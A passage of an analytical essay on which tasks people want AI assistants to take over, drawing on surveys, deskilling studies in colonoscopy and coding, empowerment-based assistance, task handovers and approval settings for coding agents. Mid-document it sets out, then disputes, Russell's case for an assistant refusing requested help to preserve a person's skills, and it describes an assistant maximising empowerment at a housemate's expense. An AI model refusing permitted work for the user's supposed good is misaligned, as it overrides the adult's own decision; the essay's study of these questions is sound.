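| Trust in the AI agent | +0.47 | 0.42 to 0.53 |
| Wish for the AI to take the lead in a team | +0.20 | 0.14 to 0.26 |
| Expected savings | +0.07 | 0.03 to 0.11 |
| Worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling | −0.08 | −0.12 to −0.03 |

Someone who trusted the agent completely wanted about 1.9 points more automation than someone who did not trust it at all. People who were extremely worried about losing fulfilment wanted only about 0.3 points less automation than people who were not worried. Trust also made more difference than worry in a second analysis, which used only the order of the answers. Each additional point of trust tripled the odds of a higher answer, and each additional point of worry lowered them by a fifth. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference once the model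 included the other factors.

These results don't establish that reliability matters six times as much as enjoyment. The question about fulfilment set a high bar, since a person can like cooking dinner without fearing that her life would be dull if she stopped. The answers about trust may also partly reflect a wish to keep the task, because someone who wants to write her own stories has little reason to say that she trusts an agent to write them. The survey offered "I enjoy doing this task myself" as a reason for wanting little or no automation, but Wheeler and colleagues do not report how many people chose it. Because all the answers came from one questionnaire, the estimates can't show what caused what.

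Respondents who wanted at least a little automation described in their own words how the AI should do the task. In 66.2 per cent of the 2,156 usable answers, they asked it to help or work alongside them, in 48.0 per cent they asked it to do the task itself, and in 25.6 per cent they asked for both. One respondent wanted an agent to suggest changes to their health routine "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Another wanted it to find a time for an appointment and ask before confirming. Wheeler and colleagues call this pattern bounded autonomy and consider it the prevailing preference.

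The evidence that people want the final say is weaker than this suggests. Only 8.8 per cent of the answers explicitly reserved the right to approve, choose or overrule. Many of the other respondents may have taken that right for granted, but some may not have wanted it, and nobody asked them directly. Still, the person with the appointment shows that someone can want to keep a decision without wanting to keep the work. She doesn't want to ring the clinic herself, only to approve the appointment.

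### What workers would hand over

People who know a task well can more easily imagine an agent doing it. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks that people in 104 occupations do on a computer. Each worker rated only familiar tasks from their own occupation. The workers first talked about their work in a recorded interview. Then, for each task, they considered how much they enjoyed it and whether they feared for their job, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted an AI system to do it for them.

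The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1 per cent of tasks. Few tasks averaged near either end of the scale, with 7.1 per cent at 4 or more and 6.2 per cent at 2 or less. When workers gave a rating of at least 3, their most common reason, chosen in 69 per cent of cases, was that automation would free their time for more valuable work. Nearly half said the task was repetitive.

Workers wanted less automation for tasks that they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and for tasks where they feared losing their job (−0.22). Both correlations are weak, but enjoyment mattered at least as much as fear of job loss. In the arts, design and media, average desire for automation was above the midpoint of the scale for only 17.1 per cent of tasks. One worker there wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but specified "No content creation."

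Shao and colleagues had 52 AI experts rate how well current systems could do the tasks, and these ratings correlated only weakly (0.17) with whether workers wanted AI to do them. They use the term "red light" zone for tasks that AI can do but workers would rather keep for themselves. An assistant that took over every task it could do would take over these too.

The audit's best-known result compares the level of human involvement that workers and experts chose for each task, on a five-level scale from an agent working alone to one that can't function without continuous human involvement. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5 per cent of tasks and the same level for 26.9 per cent, which leaves about a quarter where they chose a lower one. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often chose the middle level, an equal partnership. Editors were the only workers who mostly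 chose the highest.

Shao and colleagues interpret the 47.5 per cent as a wish for more human agency, but they asked workers how much collaboration would be *needed* to complete the task effectively. A worker who expects the AI to make mistakes will give a high answer even if she would rather never do the task again. The first rating, of how much she wants the AI to do, comes closer to what an assistant needs to know. But that rating also reflects her fear of losing income, which doesn't apply to tasks at home such as cooking.

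### When it matters who does it

For some tasks, people seem to want to stay involved mostly because of risk. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, the small survey about household robots from the previous section, 21 participants also read about four robots and ranked them by preference for each of eight household tasks. One robot acts on its own, one learns from the participant's demonstrations, and the other two are steered remotely, one by a hired professional and one by the participant. The researchers analysed six of the tasks.

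| Tasks | Typical ranking |
|---|---|
| Watering plants, fetching the mail | The independent robot or the one they had taught came first |
| Feeding the dog, playing a board game with an ill mother | The robot they steered themselves most often came first |
| Making a snack for a child with allergies, fetching medication after surgery | The robot they steered themselves came first by a wide margin and the independent one last |

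The riskier participants thought a task was, the more they wanted to be involved in it. They wanted more involvement when a robot was helping than when a person was, which suggests they trusted the robot less. All of them were under 35 and knew the robots only from descriptions and a short video, so the order of preference is more informative than any percentage.

The board game is different because risk alone doesn't explain the answers. One participant said the important thing was which robot "best represents me". If she wants her mother to have company, she may want to provide that company herself, which an assistant playing perfectly in her place would not achieve. Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots*, describe a man with a motor impairment who used a robot to play with his granddaughter for the first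 time. A robot that entertained the child without him would not have served that purpose.

This is a stronger reason to defer than enjoyment. In the dinner example, cooking gives the person pleasure and takes their time, but the dinner is the same whoever cooks it. In the board game, who plays is part of the result. An assistant that describes the objective as "mother has a game partner" has left out an important detail, who the partner is, before it weighs anything.

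### Two reasons for the same refusal

A person who says "I'll do it myself" may enjoy the task, or may expect the assistant to spoil it. Suppose two people value dinner at 100 and the time it takes to cook at 40, but only one likes cooking. Both believe the assistant would ruin half the dinners it cooked, and that a ruined dinner is worth nothing.

| | She cooks | The assistant cooks and ruins half its dinners | The assistant cooks and never fails |
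|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no pleasure in cooking | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| Enjoys cooking | 115 | 50 | 100 |

Suppose two people refuse to let an unreliable assistant cook, one because she distrusts it and the other because he enjoys cooking. When the assistant becomes reliable, the first person hands over the cooking and the second still doesn't. An assistant that mistakes his enjoyment for distrust will keep trying to persuade him by cooking better. If it mistakes her distrust for enjoyment, it will leave her with a chore she would love to be rid of.

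Both large surveys tried to set distrust aside by asking respondents to suppose that the AI could do the task completely. Trust was still the strongest predictor in Wheeler and colleagues' estimates, so respondents apparently went on imagining mistakes, perhaps because an AI can do a task completely but badly. In the interviews by Shao and colleagues, 28.0 per cent of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI. Of these, 45.0 per cent didn't trust its accuracy or reliability, 23.0 per cent feared for their jobs and 16.3 per cent missed human qualities, a category that included creative control and making one's own decisions. A better system would address only the distrust, and could increase the fear of job loss.

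### What imagined delegation leaves out

Someone who has never lived with an assistant has to guess how she would feel about having one. She may miss cooking more than she expects, or less, and the surveys can't show which mistake is more common. Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may change once people experience real errors and benefits. Their respondents were also unusually well disposed to AI, with 61.9 per cent having a positive attitude. Even after direct experience, people's ratings don't reliably predict their choices. In the robot-arm experiments, some people chose full help although it had given them little sense of control.

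Workers' stated wishes also differed from their use of AI. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of conversations with the chatbot Claude in the winter of 2024–25. Shao and colleagues see this as a sign of unmet needs that are hidden by early adopters' habits. It could equally mean that workers who say they want automation don't always seek it, or that these occupations employ few people.

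Asking about money should make such answers more precise, but the question Wheeler and colleagues used doesn't identify the people who want to keep a task. They asked what respondents would pay for an automated version, and 28.8 per cent of the answers for a one-off service were zero. The analysis excluded negative amounts, so zero was the lowest answer that counted. The person who enjoys cooking would lose 15 points if the assistant took over, so she would give up to 15 points to prevent it. In the survey she gives the same answer, zero, as someone who doesn't care who cooks.

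### Paying to keep a decision

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed a laboratory experiment to measure what people give up to decide for themselves. One participant, the principal, could keep the right to make a decision about a project or delegate it to another participant, the agent. Whoever held the right chose the project and how much effort to put in, which affected the probability of success. The principal was therefore choosing between two lotteries over sums of money, one from keeping the decision and one from delegating it.

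If a principal refuses to delegate, that alone doesn't show that she values deciding. She may expect the agent to be lazy, or dislike the risk in the agent's choice. Bartling and colleagues dealt with this in two steps:

1. They found the point at which she was indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it, by having her state the lowest effort from the agent for which she would give it up.
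2. They measured what each of the two resulting lotteries was worth to her with no decision attached. This is its certainty equivalent, the sure sum that she considers as good as the lottery.

At the point of indifference, the following must hold:

certainty equivalent of keeping + intrinsic value of the decision right = certainty equivalent of delegating.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a principal's own plan gives her a lottery worth 100 points, and that she delegates only when the agent's effort would make the lottery from delegating worth at least 112. At 112, she considers the two options equal even though delegating gives her a lottery worth 12 points more. She is therefore willing to give up 12 points to remain the one who decides.

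The comparison rules out risk aversion and the agent's possible laziness as explanations. If a participant dislikes risk, she puts a lower price on both lotteries when she judges them on their own. The second lottery also reflects the effort at which she was willing to delegate, so its price already accounts for the agent's possible laziness. Any remaining difference between the two prices can't come from the money she expects to receive. A large majority of participants placed a positive value on the decision right itself.

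A later paper, *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020), used experiments in France and Japan to study why people value control for its own sake. Participants in both countries did value it this way. The paper considered three motives, which were independence from others, power over them and self-reliance, and only self-reliance had a significant effect. The question is still open, because other experiments point to a dislike of interference. If people want to rely on themselves, they lose something when any helper takes over, but if they dislike interference, they may mind a machine more or less than a person.

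This is better evidence than a survey answer, because the participants' choices affected their earnings. But it concerns making decisions, and a laboratory project offers none of the pleasure of cooking. The agents were also people, so the experiment doesn't show how much anyone would pay to keep a decision from a machine. It does show that an assistant can know exactly how much money each option will bring and still not know the person's whole objective. Someone who hates cooking may value choosing the menu, and she can still choose it if the assistant cooks. A good enough alternative can outweigh her preference for choosing, but not the need for her permission.

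### How an assistant can learn what to leave alone

An assistant can ask whether a person wants to keep a task, and it seldom needs to ask more than once for each kind of task. Suppose it thinks she is equally likely to get 55 points of enjoyment from cooking or none. If it takes over without asking, she gets 100 points. If it asks and follows her answer, she gets either 115 or 100, an average of 107.5, so asking gains her 7.5 points per dinner. If the question takes up attention worth 10 points to her, it isn't worth asking for a single dinner. Over a hundred dinners, asking once gains her 750 points for the same 10 points of attention.

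When an assistant asks whether someone wants to keep a task, the wording has to separate enjoyment from distrust. A person might say no to "Shall I cook?" because they enjoy cooking or because they doubt the assistant would do it well. "If I cooked it exactly as you would, would you still rather do it yourself?" comes closer to the preference, although some people will find it hard to imagine an assistant that never makes mistakes. The task categories should also be narrow. Someone who loves cooking for friends on a Saturday may be glad to have someone else make dinner on a Tuesday, and an assistant that treats both as "cooking" will be wrong on one of those days.

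An assistant can learn which tasks a person wants to keep by watching which ones she takes back, without asking her, but it has to consider when she does so. Suppose it thinks she is equally likely to enjoy cooking or to distrust its cooking. If she takes over after a ruined dinner, the assistant learns almost nothing, because she would probably do so in either case. Suppose that after ten good dinners in a row, a person who enjoys cooking would take over 60 per cent of the time and one who had been distrustful only 10 per cent. If she takes over then, the probability that she enjoys cooking rises from 50 to 86 per cent.

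She may also leave things as they are because objecting takes effort. Many people in the robot-arm experiment left the dial where they found it, and a person who comes home to a finished dinner can no longer choose to cook it. An assistant that takes over first and waits for complaints will therefore underestimate how much she wants to do herself. It learns more if it sometimes waits to see whether she starts a task.

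The assistant can often avoid the choice between all and nothing by offering to do only the tedious parts. Wheeler and colleagues recommend this, and it matches the wishes of the artists who wanted help with their workflow but not with their art. The 40 points of time and 55 of enjoyment in the dinner example might be spread like this:

| Part of the work | Her time | Her enjoyment | Who should do it |
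|---|---|---|---|
| Washing and chopping | 15 | 5 | The assistant |
| Cooking and tasting | 10 | 45 | She |
| Cleaning up | 15 | 5 | The assistant |

With this division she gets 100 − 10 + 45 = 135 points, compared with 115 if she does everything and 100 if the assistant does. The assistant can find this division without knowing the exact figures. It can offer to clean up, which few people will mind, and wait for her to mention the chopping.

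The sum is right only if she enjoys the cooking just as much when someone else does the chopping and cleaning. She might enjoy it less if part of the pleasure was in making a dinner from start to finish. If handing over those tasks lowered her enjoyment of the cooking by more than 20 points, she would be better off doing everything herself.

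## Handing tasks back to preserve skill and choice

A person may keep a task for herself because she enjoys it. Even if she hates cooking, though, she may want to cook now and then to keep the skill, in case her assistant breaks down or she moves somewhere without one.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Stuart Russell starts from the principle that a machine's only purpose should be to realise human preferences. He says that in the long run, people don't want to become enfeebled, or so dependent on machines that they lose their abilities and autonomy. He concludes that a well-designed machine would count this preference along with the others, so it would sometimes refuse to tie someone's shoelaces, just as parents eventually stop tying their child's.

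The machine refuses even though it knows she wants her shoes tied, because of something else it knows about her. The argument therefore applies even to an assistant with no uncertainty about what the person wants.

The argument for handing the task back assumes a lot about the person's preferences. People in general may not want to be enfeebled, but nobody wants to keep every skill, and this person may not care about this one. If she does, she may still care more about saving time. The argument also assumes that practice preserves the skill and that refusing works better than offering to teach her. The comparison with parents relies on two further facts that may not hold for an adult: a parent has authority over a small child, and the child will have to tie shoelaces for decades without the parent.

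Russell's larger concern is whole societies. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, mostly because society would stop functioning if they didn't. If machines remove that need, he thinks the habit of learning could decay quickly. This could happen even if everyone chose sensibly, since one person who stops learning loses little while others still know how things work. But the loss only appears when millions of people make the same choice, so it is a better reason to change schools than to refuse to help one adult.

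### What practice is worth

Suppose a household repair takes a person 40 minutes alone and 10 minutes with her assistant, so help saves her 30 minutes today. If she does it alone, each later repair that she has to do without help will take 5 minutes less. With *n* such repairs to come, handing the task back gains her

5*n* − 30 minutes.

| Later repairs without the assistant | Saved later | Net gain from practising today |
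|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −30 minutes |
| 3 | 15 | −15 |
| 6 | 30 | 0 |
| 12 | 60 | +30 |

Handing a repair back to her saves her time overall only if the assistant will be absent for more than six later repairs. If she expects 100 more repairs, that is more than 6 per cent of them. If the assistant is absent for only 1 per cent, she loses an average of 25 minutes overall by practising, so the case for practice weakens as assistants become more reliable.

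Even this may overstate the benefit, because she also learns from the repairs she does during absences. If she stops improving after doing six repairs on her own, practising today only means she does one of those slow repairs sooner, and at best she loses no time overall.

Practice can be worth much more if it prevents mistakes. Suppose it lowers the chance that she ruins a repair from 3 to 2 per cent, and that she loses 50 hours when she ruins one. Practice then saves her another 30 minutes on average each time the assistant is absent, so a single absence is enough to justify it. She may also value the skill for its own sake. If being able to do the repair is worth more to her than the 30 minutes she spends practising, practice is worthwhile even with an assistant that never fails. Russell's argument relies on this preference, which can't be inferred from a calculation of time saved.

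### Losing a skill

The example assumes that skill depends on practice without help. The best-known evidence that experts lose skill when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 examinations. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

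The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

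The study is observational, and patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that the groups may have differed in other ways, and notes that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking, which could affect the rate considerably.

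*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had detection software, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

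| Doctors | Measure | Before the software | Later, without its help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | At least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. The inexperienced doctors had found more polyps while the software was on, but the improvement didn't last. The trial can't rule out a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 per cent. The inexperienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could hide a loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

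Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing that may explain the conflicting results. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The decline may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the software. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing.

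The Polish study also suggests that handing back every other task may not preserve skill. After the software arrived, the doctors did nearly half of the examinations in the study without it, yet their detection rate fell. If the software caused the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. The doctors may instead have changed how they looked at the screen. Zhou cites an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when detection software was on.

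### Failing to acquire one

Beginners have no skill to lose, but they can fail to acquire one if an assistant does the task for them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who had to use an unfamiliar programming library. They randomly chose which engineers had access to an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, then gave everyone a quiz. In its summary, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), Anthropic, the AI company where the project took place, reports average scores of 50 per cent with the assistant and 67 per cent without. Engineers with the assistant finished about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

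The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a person most needs to check an assistant's work. People who coded by hand made more errors and had to fix them, which may be how they learned. But the quiz came minutes after the task, so it doesn't show how much either group remembered later. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar gap in an experiment with programming students, and it was still there after 48 hours. Students with ChatGPT scored 89 per cent on the assignment, against 69 per cent without it, but recalled less of what they had submitted.

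Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) reported larger trials in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In one, people solved 12 fraction problems, some with an AI model that already had the answers. The researchers then took the model away without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for those who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped nearly twice as many.

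Part of that gap came from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded people who solved too few of the practice problems, but weaker participants with AI could have it solve those problems for them. This removed 43 of 163 people from the group without AI and only 6 of 191 from the group with it. In a second trial, Liu and colleagues selected people by a test taken before any help. The gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent, which was still significant, but the difference in skipped problems no longer was.

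The results of the second trial also varied with how people said they had used the AI:

| Use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Solved afterwards, alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| No AI available | – | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the AI, so the results don't establish that hints are harmless and answers are harmful. Those who ignored it did better than those who never had it. Ignoring an assistant doesn't teach fractions, so the groups probably differed in ways that the easy first test didn't detect. The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who had asked for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, against 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. Weaker players may have asked more often.

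Help can also improve how well people later work alone. Fan's review, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised the scores they later got without it by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. Those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant.

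Other studies in the review cover longer periods. In a trial with 120 people, those who could use a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) follows millions of interactions on a mathematics learning platform for almost three years after ChatGPT's release. According to Fan's summary, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve, and they did better on unsupervised work but worse on supervised tests of what they remembered.

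Fan concludes that the evidence doesn't support a claim about the whole population in either direction. The trials that measure learning are small, and the companies with data on millions of users see only what people produce with help. Likewise, an assistant can see that the person finishes her repairs faster with its help, but not how she would manage alone.

### Helping and teaching at once

An assistant can give partial help with a task instead of doing it or refusing it. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 secondary-school students practised mathematics with one of two AI tutors or with none. Both tutors used the same model, but one gave answers freely and the other gave hints.

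| | Practice with the tutor | Later exam without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor that gave answers | 48% better than with no tutor | 17% worse |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% better | No detectable difference |

This study randomised who got hints, so its comparison is stronger than the one in Liu and colleagues' trial. Students who got hints showed no detectable loss, but they did no better in the exam than students with no tutor, despite having done much better in practice. Good results during practice are therefore a poor sign of learning, even with a tutor designed to teach.

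Giving less help is not always better either. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, also in Fan's review, some received specific suggestions about their work and others received only prompts to reflect on it. The specific suggestions roughly tripled the odds that a student revised the work. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the prompts. Similarly, a person who has never fixed a tap will learn little from an assistant that only asks her questions about it.

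The assistant can also swap roles with her, so that she does the task and it gives feedback. In a trial with 968 people who practised responding to others with empathy, this kind of feedback improved their performance by almost one standard deviation.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that kept the recommendation but changed the explanation. The system recommended exercises for other people, predicted what a typical person would have chosen, and explained only why its own choice was better than the predicted one. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved participants' later unaided decisions more than an ordinary list of reasons did. Decisions made with the system's help were equally accurate with either kind of explanation.

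Participants learned roughly as much when they had to choose before seeing the recommendation, but they felt less competent and less autonomous. An assistant can therefore use its model of a person to work out what she is likely to misunderstand, without testing her each time. The experiment measured only short-term learning and used the same prediction for every participant.

### Empowerment as an aim

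All these designs teach a particular skill for a particular task. An assistant could instead try to keep as many futures as possible open to the person, whatever she wants from them. Empowerment measures how much her actions can influence future states:

empowerment(*s*) = max [H(*s*′) − H(*s*′ | her actions)].

Here *s*′ is the state after a fixed number of steps from *s*, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. The formula measures how much her choice of actions determines where she ends up. If she can reliably reach any of eight places, her empowerment is 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. If she ends up in one of the eight at random regardless of what she does, her empowerment is 0.

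In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) built an assistant that adds the person's empowerment, weighted by a constant, to its reward. They describe a corridor where heavy objects block a person's way. A robot could carry her to the end, or it could move the objects and let her walk. Rewarding the robot for her empowerment favours clearing the way, and doesn't require information about where she is going.

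They tested this in a simulated grid where four blocks surrounded a person and a robot could move them. The table gives the results of 100 trials with each method:

| What the robot did | Person reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Knew her goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| Inferred it from two options, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Inferred it from two options, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
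| Inferred it from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Raised her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When inference failed, the robot had put a block on the person's goal. She then waited beside it, which gave the robot no new information, so the block stayed. A robot acting to increase her empowerment would have moved it. Du and colleagues also tried a simpler measure with real people landing a simulated spacecraft. The assistant learned to steady the craft, and people landed it successfully more often.

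An assistant that already knows a person's goal gets her there in less than half as many steps as one that tries to empower her, so empowerment is a slow substitute for knowing the goal. A well-informed assistant might still choose to empower her because she remains the one who acts and can change her mind on the way.

Empowerment is less suited to preserving skill than its name suggests. It is calculated from the best use a person could make of her actions, whether or not she knows how to do it. If she forgets how to cook, she can still make every movement that cooking requires, so her empowerment stays the same. To preserve skill, a designer would have to count only what she can actually do, and look far enough ahead for practice to matter. The formula also counts every distinguishable state equally, so being able to arrange the spice jars in fifty ways would count for more than being able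 to leave the house by either of two doors.

Du and colleagues' experiments each involved one person, but most homes and workplaces have several. Suppose two people share a flat and each can reach eight places, which gives each of them 3 bits of empowerment. An assistant working for one of them pushes a heavy cupboard out of her way and into the other person's doorway. She can now reach 16 places, which raises her empowerment to 4 bits, but he can reach only two, which lowers his to 1 bit.

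An assistant that maximizes the sum of their empowerment would not make this move, because the total falls from 6 bits to 5. But if confining him to a single place let her reach 128, the total would rise to 7 bits, so the assistant could still leave him with no choices. To protect him, a designer needs to set a minimum empowerment for each person or forbid the assistant from reducing anyone's options without consent.

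### An adult who asks for help has decided

None of this shows that an assistant may refuse to help. An adult who asks it to do a repair has decided how to spend her evening. She may know that she will be slower next time and accept that, as people do when they hire a plumber. Parents who stop tying a child's shoelaces have authority over someone who can't yet judge what she will need. The assistant has no such authority over the adult, even if it predicts that she will later be glad it refused.

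Refusal also reduces the choice it is supposed to protect. If the assistant helps on request, she can still practise whenever she likes by not asking, but a refusal forces her to practise. She is certain to lose 30 minutes, for a benefit that the evidence on skill loss leaves doubtful for any particular person and task. She also can't easily tell a refusal for her own good from one that saves the company money on computing. A person who wants her assistant to look after her long-term interests has good reason to insist that it do so with her knowledge.

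Defenders of refusal can reply that the person has made more than one decision. Someone learning French may tell her assistant in January not to translate her homework, then ask it to in March. If the assistant declines, it is following her earlier instruction. Prior consent is the best answer to the objection, but the rule she agrees to has to cover what happens if she changes her mind. A rule she can cancel at once works as a reminder. If she wants something firmer, she could require a day's delay before she can cancel it, with an exception for emergencies. She should make this choice herself, because an assistant that decides which of her instructions reflects what she really wants is still taking the decision from her.

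If she hasn't given such an instruction, the assistant can offer to do the repair in 10 minutes or talk her through it in 40. The offer respects her decision and makes her aware of a tradeoff she may not have considered, because people who get answers easily may not notice that they are learning less. The assistant needs to offer this only once for each kind of task, and she should be able to turn the offer off.

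The assistant could also teach only on request. Anthropic's summary mentions learning modes that users can switch on in Claude Code and ChatGPT. Many people may not use them. In Liu and colleagues' second trial, 61 per cent of participants used the AI mainly for answers and 27 per cent for hints. But those participants had no particular reason to get better at fractions, so their choice may have been sensible. Low take-up counts against teaching on request only if people who want to learn don't choose it either.

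Sometimes an assistant should hand a task back for the sake of someone other than the person it is helping. A patient needs a doctor who can find adenomas when the software fails, and a hospital may require doctors to show that they still can. Such a rule isn't paternalistic, because it protects patients and the hospital has authority over how its staff work. At home, the person asking for help usually bears the consequences herself, so the assistant should teach her, offer to hand the task back, and warn her about losing the skill, but refuse to do the task only under a rule she has accepted.

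### How to hand a task back

A person who has agreed to take a task back can still fail at it if she gets it at a bad moment. Liu and colleagues removed their assistant without warning, which was useful for an experiment and would be dangerous with a hot pan. A safer handover has five steps:

1. Choose a moment when nothing urgent is happening, and warn her beforehand.
2. Put the task in a state that can wait, for example by turning down the heat.
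3. Tell her what is done, what is still running, what comes next and by when, and what might be wrong.
4. Check that she can continue by having her do the next small step.
5. Agree aloud that the task is now hers, then stop acting on it but stay available.

How early the assistant has to warn the person depends on how long she needs to take over. Suppose the oil in a pan will start to smoke in 4 minutes, and she needs 1 minute to reach the kitchen, 2 to understand the situation and 2 to act. She needs 5 minutes in total, so the assistant should take the pan off the heat before handing it over.

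When an assistant hands a task back, its summary should be short and include the parts the assistant is unsure of. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who had worked with AI were weakest at finding errors, so someone who takes over an assistant's unfinished work is likely to miss its mistakes unless the assistant points out where they might be. The summary should also list any choices the assistant made for the person, such as replacing cream with yoghurt, while the person can still reverse them.

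Asking "Can you take over?" is a weak check, because people tend to say yes even when they can't. Suppose nine out of ten people can continue the task, and all of them say yes, as do 80 per cent of those who can't. A yes then raises the assistant's confidence that the person can continue only from 90 to about 92 per cent. Having the person try the next step is a stronger check. If 95 per cent of those who can continue get it right, but only 10 per cent of those who can't, a correct step raises the assistant's confidence from 90 to about 99 per cent. If the person gets it wrong, the assistant can explain the step, offer to carry on, or leave the task in a safe state until the person is ready.

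This check applies to handovers the assistant starts. If she reaches for the pan herself, the assistant should let go as soon as it safely can and warn her about the hot handle, without first making her show she can cook.

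## Setting and checking the limits of agents in use

When a kitchen assistant reaches for a pan, the person can usually see it and object. A language-model agent works on a computer, where it can run programs, edit files and send messages faster than anyone can read. A person who gives it a long task has to settle beforehand when she will have a say. Most agents offer some mix of four settings:

| Setting | What the person decides | What it costs her |
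|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | Whether each action goes ahead | Constant interruptions |
| Approving a plan | The approach, before work starts | Time to read the plan, and the risk that later steps depart from it |
| Free action within a scope | Which kinds of action the agent may take | The effort of defining the scope, and mistakes she sees only afterwards |
| Interrupting at will | When to stop the agent | She has to keep watching, and may be too late |

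Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in an hour (the numbers are invented). If its user spends 5 seconds approving each one, the approvals take about 17 minutes, and the interruptions let her do little else during the hour. Reading a plan might take her 4 minutes, while watching closely enough to interrupt in time takes the whole hour.

### What people approve and what they reject

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, originally asked for approval before each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes. Most single actions are harmless, so users could approve nearly all of them without being careless. But a question is worth asking only if the answer might change what happens, and users reject plans about 13 times as often as single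 actions.

Anthropic also tested how carefully people read the requests. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands. They caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89.0 per cent of the same commands. It missed only six of those that testers rejected, so requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 89.6 per cent.

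The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with files they would hate to lose. Anthropic has a stake in the result, and it doesn't report how often the check blocked safe commands in this study. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit. It suggests that approving each step protects people least on long tasks, which are the ones they most want an agent to do.

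In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default on most of its plans for individuals and teams. The agent now acts without asking unless the check blocks an action as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the person's environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the person. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking about each step. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

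A person's own rules can be a weak limit. By June 2026, about half of the people using the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, including programs that delete files. Someone who writes such a rule probably only wants the approval requests to stop, but she has authorised almost everything. A quarter of sessions began with permission checks switched off. The automated check can catch some of what such rules let through, but it checks for harm, so it can't detect that a person wanted to write a particular part of the program herself.

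### How habits change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code before the default changed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

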